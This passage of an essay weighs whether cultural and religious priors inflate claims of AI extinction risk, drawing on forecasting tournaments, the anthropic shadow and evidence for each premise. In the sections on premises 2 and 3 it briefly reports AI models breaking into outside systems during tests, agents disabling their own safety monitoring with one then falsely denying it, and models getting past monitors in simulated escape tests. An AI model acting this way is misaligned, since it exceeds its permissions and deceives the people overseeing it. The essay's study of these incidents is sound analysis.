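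Thomas explains why the shadow seems convincing by comparing it to a study of diet. If David looks for ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food, their not having died young of a heart attack is no evidence about the food, because he chose them for having lived so long. If he had picked ten young people on that diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for it. People who believe in the shadow assume that we are like the centenarians David chose. Thomas thinks they have missed half the evidence. Given that life has survived, the true rate of eruptions is probably higher than the record suggests, but life's survival is itself evidence that the rate is low.

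Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their degrees of belief to the known odds even when the outcome affects how many people exist. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. But anyone who uses the anthropic shadow to defend AI warnings still has to answer the two-guns case, and should probably look for a better argument.

### What surviving so far can show

Even if the anthropic shadow were real, it would hide only disasters that leave no survivors. A war that ended European civilization would have left plenty of witnesses, as would the famines predicted for the 1970s. The shadow therefore can't explain most of the failed predictions in Landau-Taylor's history. It also wouldn't hide a permanent loss of human control over the future, which is the other half of the AI extinction claim, because people would still be around to notice.

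If total extinction were a frequent danger, the record should contain many near misses. One reply to *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made this point and noted that scientists know of few or none. Ćirković and colleagues mention one possible case, the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people.

So survival is good evidence about some dangers. Thomas works through an estimate in which our species' roughly 200,000 years of survival support an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in 100,000 per year. Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars were around for all of that time, so we can be fairly confident that they are unlikely to kill everyone in the coming century.

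None of those 200,000 years included a machine more capable than the people who built it. Ćirković and colleagues say that it is generally difficult to use the statistics of deep history to learn about dangers that people create. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that estimates of AI risk depend on theoretical arguments and expert judgement because there is no historical data. Landau-Taylor's hundred years of false alarms are more relevant, but they are a record of how people predict disasters. They can show that people who warn about new technology tend to exaggerate, but not what AI will do.

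Anna has eaten wild mushrooms every autumn for thirty years and has never been ill. This is excellent evidence that the kinds she has eaten are safe. Suppose a new kind appears behind her house, and a neighbour who has been wrong about six other kinds says it is poisonous. She has some reason to doubt him, but she still doesn't know whether it is safe to eat.

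## Which steps of the AI argument rest on judgement that culture could shape

Nobody can test the AI extinction claim the way Anna could test the new mushroom, by sending it to a laboratory. People who want to judge the claim on its merits have to decide how plausible each of the four premises is. The critic's best debunking argument is that even someone who checks the premises carefully relies on a sense of what is plausible, and a culture that has expected a final catastrophe for two thousand years may have formed that sense.

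Judging the AI argument on its merits doesn't fully answer the worry about its religious ancestry, because readers have to estimate how likely each premise is. The proof that there is no largest prime needs no such estimates, since each step either follows or doesn't. Someone who gives premise 1 of the AI argument a probability of 0.8 and the other three 0.5 each gets a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who accepts the 0.8 but gives the other three 0.2 each gets about 0.6%, and neither person has made a mistake in logic.

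Suppose Anna and Carl check the field guide together and find that the mushrooms could be either of two similar species, one of them deadly. Anna, who grew up with stories about poison, thinks they look more like the deadly one, while Carl thinks they look more like the other. Both have now consulted the evidence, but their childhoods may still be affecting their answers.

This applies to Carl as much as to Anna. A sceptic who feels that the world mostly carries on as before, or that people can always switch a machine off, also got that feeling from somewhere, perhaps from growing up in a rich and peaceful country. If Vavova is right that people should revise a belief only as far as they have independent reason to think it mistaken, learning that their background shaped their sense of what is plausible isn't enough reason to revise it, since everyone's background does that.

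The stronger the evidence, the less a person's starting point matters. Suppose one person gives a claim a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, and then a test produces a result that is 10,000 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. They should move to 99.99% and 99%, so their starting points hardly matter any more. If the result is only twice as probable, they should move to 67% and 2%. A cultural explanation therefore matters most for premises that nobody can test well.

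### Premise 1: people will build AI systems far more capable than people

Premise 1 has the most measurement behind it. The research group METR measures the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median AI expert on the Institute's panel had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

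Whether a model finished one of these tasks doesn't depend on what anyone grew up believing. But premise 1 needs more than skill at software, because it is about systems far more capable than people in general. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. So anyone who accepts premise 1 still has to extrapolate, and a longing for paradise could make them too eager to do so.

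But people with very different views of the danger extrapolate in much the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether most members would agree before 2100 that "artificial general intelligence" exists. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and expected it in 2050 if it happened at all. The "superforecasters", who have very good records of predicting events a year or two ahead, also said 80%, and expected it in 2047.

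### Premise 2: those systems may pursue goals that conflict with human goals

For years the main support for premise 2 was reasoning and thought experiments like Bostrom's paperclip factory. Developers have now published real cases of AI systems doing things their makers didn't want. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described everything as a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did.

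ABC News reported two cases at OpenAI in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases weaken Andreessen's objection that AI has no goals, because a system that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not it wants anything. They don't show that more capable systems would have lasting aims of their own. That conclusion extrapolates from a few years of evidence, and a reader's background could easily affect whether they draw it. People who know the stories of the Antichrist and the Dajjal may see the agent that denied what it had done as a deceiver, while people who have spent their careers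 fixing software may put the denial down to a bug. Experiments can narrow this disagreement, for instance by changing an agent's instructions and checking whether the behaviour stops.

### Premise 3: people may be unable to correct or stop them

The evidence for premise 3 is more indirect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things human overseers read. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often than earlier ones got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

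So overseeing AI is getting harder, at least by current methods. But people can still correct today's systems, and nobody can test whether people could stop a far more capable system until one exists. Published incidents are also an incomplete guide. It is reassuring that people noticed every one of them, but an incident nobody noticed would not be reported.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after that survey closed, on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though the company had already released them. How much this reassures someone probably depends on how much they trust governments, and that trust varies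 a good deal between countries and has little to do with scripture.

### Premise 4: the result could be human extinction

Nobody has measured anything close to premise 4. The nearest evidence concerns particular weapons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes OpenAI's scale for the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model can reach the "high" level by giving meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. At the start of 2025, forecasters gave a median 30% chance that a model would reach that level within the year, and one did. This is a serious danger, but a person having a biological weapon is far less severe than human extinction.

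Forecasts also exist, but they record people's judgement and can't replace a test of it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe that only just met this definition would leave about seven billion people alive, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

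People also argue from analogy. Worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. When humans reached new continents, for example, many large mammals died out. The analogy is a reason for concern, but AI systems depend on people to keep power stations running, while humans had no such dependence on those mammals. A commenter on the study noted that supply chains have never been automated enough to run without people. If that remains true, a system that killed everyone would soon stop working, unless it had first built machines to do the work.

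A critic who thinks religion has inflated the AI extinction claim can argue this most easily about premise 4, the least testable of the four. In judging it, a reader might rely on the suspect features of the story, such as a sudden end and an all-powerful agent. But even if the critic showed that premise 4 rests entirely on inherited fear, they would still have to address the other half of the claim, a permanent loss of human control.

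### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people with opposing views together to see whether argument would make them agree. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its summary of the results, reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid participants for persuading others.

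People who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Part of each estimate may have reflected a general sense of how dangerous the world is, which upbringing or personality could shape. Another possible explanation is that people who had studied one neglected danger went on to study others.

The sense of danger may also come from effective altruism, a much younger culture than the Abrahamic one. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists had discussed extinction for years. Attendance doesn't make the experts wrong, since people who take a danger seriously have good reason to join a group that works on it. But a critic looking for a social cause would probably learn more from these meetups than from the Book of Revelation.

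When the researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format of the question probably affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would change the headline numbers a lot.

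In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people, 11 sceptics and 11 who were worried about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried group were all specialists, whom the organizers had found through the effective altruism community and the foundation Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks they read, forecast and argued online and by video. These were their median answers by the end:

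| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

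Both groups were about equally confident that very capable AI will arrive this century. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether it would still be difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone. These disagreements correspond closely to the claim about speed in premise 1 and to premises 2, 3 and 4.

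The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what has happened to less intelligent species. The worried group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

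This is what the inherited-prior problem predicts. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% would need evidence about 200 times more probable if the danger is real than if it is not to reach 20%. The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the groups together, and one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

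Both starting assumptions come from history, not religion, but each side has chosen a different part of it. One commenter still suspected the worried group of bias, because people draw a "quasi-religious sense of meaning" from stories of salvation and damnation, and because AI safety researchers would be some of the most important people in history if they were right. The commenter added that the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. That is a fair reason to scrutinize the worried group, but superforecasters also have an identity to protect, as people who don't fall for dramatic stories.

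### How their forecasts about AI turned out

The commenter also thought that a complicated argument should lose credibility if it fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction. Those people's record on AI has since got worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by 2025. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and the experts 8.6%.

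Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the assumption that the world changes slowly misled the superforecasters about AI's abilities, that is some reason to doubt it when it supports their low estimates of extinction risk. It isn't a strong reason, because they were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, so they didn't always expect change to be too slow. Neither group did better than a simple rule that continued existing trends.

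The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

The superforecasters have responded to the evidence. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The sceptics gave their 0.12% estimate in 2023, before the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said then that demonstrations would move them more than theory, so they might give a different answer today.

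### Have people who warn about AI been right a lot?

Dylan Matthews, a journalist who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015, wrote afterwards that speculation about AI was distracting a movement that could do a great deal for poor people and animals. In 2026 he wrote that he had been wrong. Before OpenAI existed, the people he met already expected AI to become hugely important, and he now trusts that community's predictions much more.

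Matthews has a point, and it counts against dismissing these people as cranks. But he credits them with predicting that AI would matter enormously, which mainly concerns premise 1. The people he remembers also include Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the character of its model Claude. People at the same conference who made bad predictions and left the field are less likely to appear in such an account. Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, earlier technological optimists whose forecasts often went badly wrong.

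A survey with fixed questions is a better test. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes how 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. AI Digest promoted the survey through its own social media, mailing list and contacts, so the respondents were not typical of anyone else. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

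| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
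| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts for the tests of ability were good. They underestimated revenue, which doesn't fit the idea that doom-minded people always exaggerate, but they expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. People who are very worried about something may overestimate how soon others will share their worry.

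The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also did well in the survey. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three staff who came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but names only those who agreed to share their results. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the project assessed its own scenario and found that OpenAI's revenue had run slightly ahead of it, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The company's market value and the speed-up of AI research by AI were both behind.

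These results are weak evidence about premise 4. A person can foresee a technology's power and still be wrong about what it will do to the world. In Landau-Taylor's history, people correctly expected more destructive weapons but wrongly expected them to end European civilization. People who warned about AI deserve some credit on premises 2 and 3, since they said long ago that AI systems might pursue tasks in ways nobody wanted and get around oversight, and some systems now do both. But most of those warnings came without a probability or a date, so it is hard to say how much credit they deserve.

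One commenter on the tournament noted that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. If both sides expect the same events until 2030, those events can't show which side is right about extinction.

### Who has to justify their starting point?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof falls on those who claim that AI poses a large existential risk soon, or who make other striking claims about the distant future. He argues that such claims are not very plausible to begin with, so they should start with a low probability, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to raise it much.

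Thorstad criticises a common answer to this. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, has argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad replies that such arguments assume the 1% without justifying it. He invents the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which all future people are tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and gives it a probability below 10 to the power of −100. There are countless stories of this kind, and at most one of any set of incompatible stories can be true, so most of them must have a tiny probability, and giving one as much as 1% requires an argument.

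This works well against detailed stories like the bad ending of *AI 2027*, but less well against the AI extinction claim, which covers every way AI might kill everyone or take permanent control. The claim that neither will happen also covers a vast number of stories, and counting the stories in each group doesn't show how probable either group is.

Much of Thorstad's essay is about the "time of perils" hypothesis. Its strong form is that existential risk is now perhaps 10–20% per century, will soon fall to at most a ten-thousandth of that, and will stay low for a million years or more. People use the hypothesis to argue that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly valuable because it would protect an immense future. Someone could reject both the hypothesis and this argument and still think AI might kill the people alive today.

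Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. His numbers were only illustrations, and he had not been trying to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. He also argued, more generally, that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that it "stacks the deck" to treat one's own starting point as correct until somebody proves otherwise. He pointed out that people insure against house fires even though they are unlikely.

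Chappell is right that a sceptic's starting point has no special status merely because it is sceptical. Thorstad's experience shows how strongly a profession can share such a starting point. He reports that the most common reason journals reject his papers criticizing effective altruism is that referees or editors think the views he criticizes are too weak to be worth discussing. They may have judged those views well, but they may also have learned from their colleagues which ideas sound silly, just as a churchgoer learns which ones sound true. Unless we know how closely they have looked at the arguments, their agreement is no better evidence than that of Ben's neighbours.

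This doesn't mean that all starting points are equally good. Thorstad can point to the record of failed predictions of doom, and Chappell's side can point to AI's rapid progress and the published incidents. People on either side can examine this evidence, whatever they grew up believing. Someone who calls a claim implausible "to begin with" should be able to say which evidence of this kind they have in mind, and so should someone who gives it 20%.

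Chappell recommends that people who disagree step back to more neutral ground and offer each other arguments. Participants in the 2023 study spent eight weeks doing roughly that. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the arguments weren't what changed their estimates. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.
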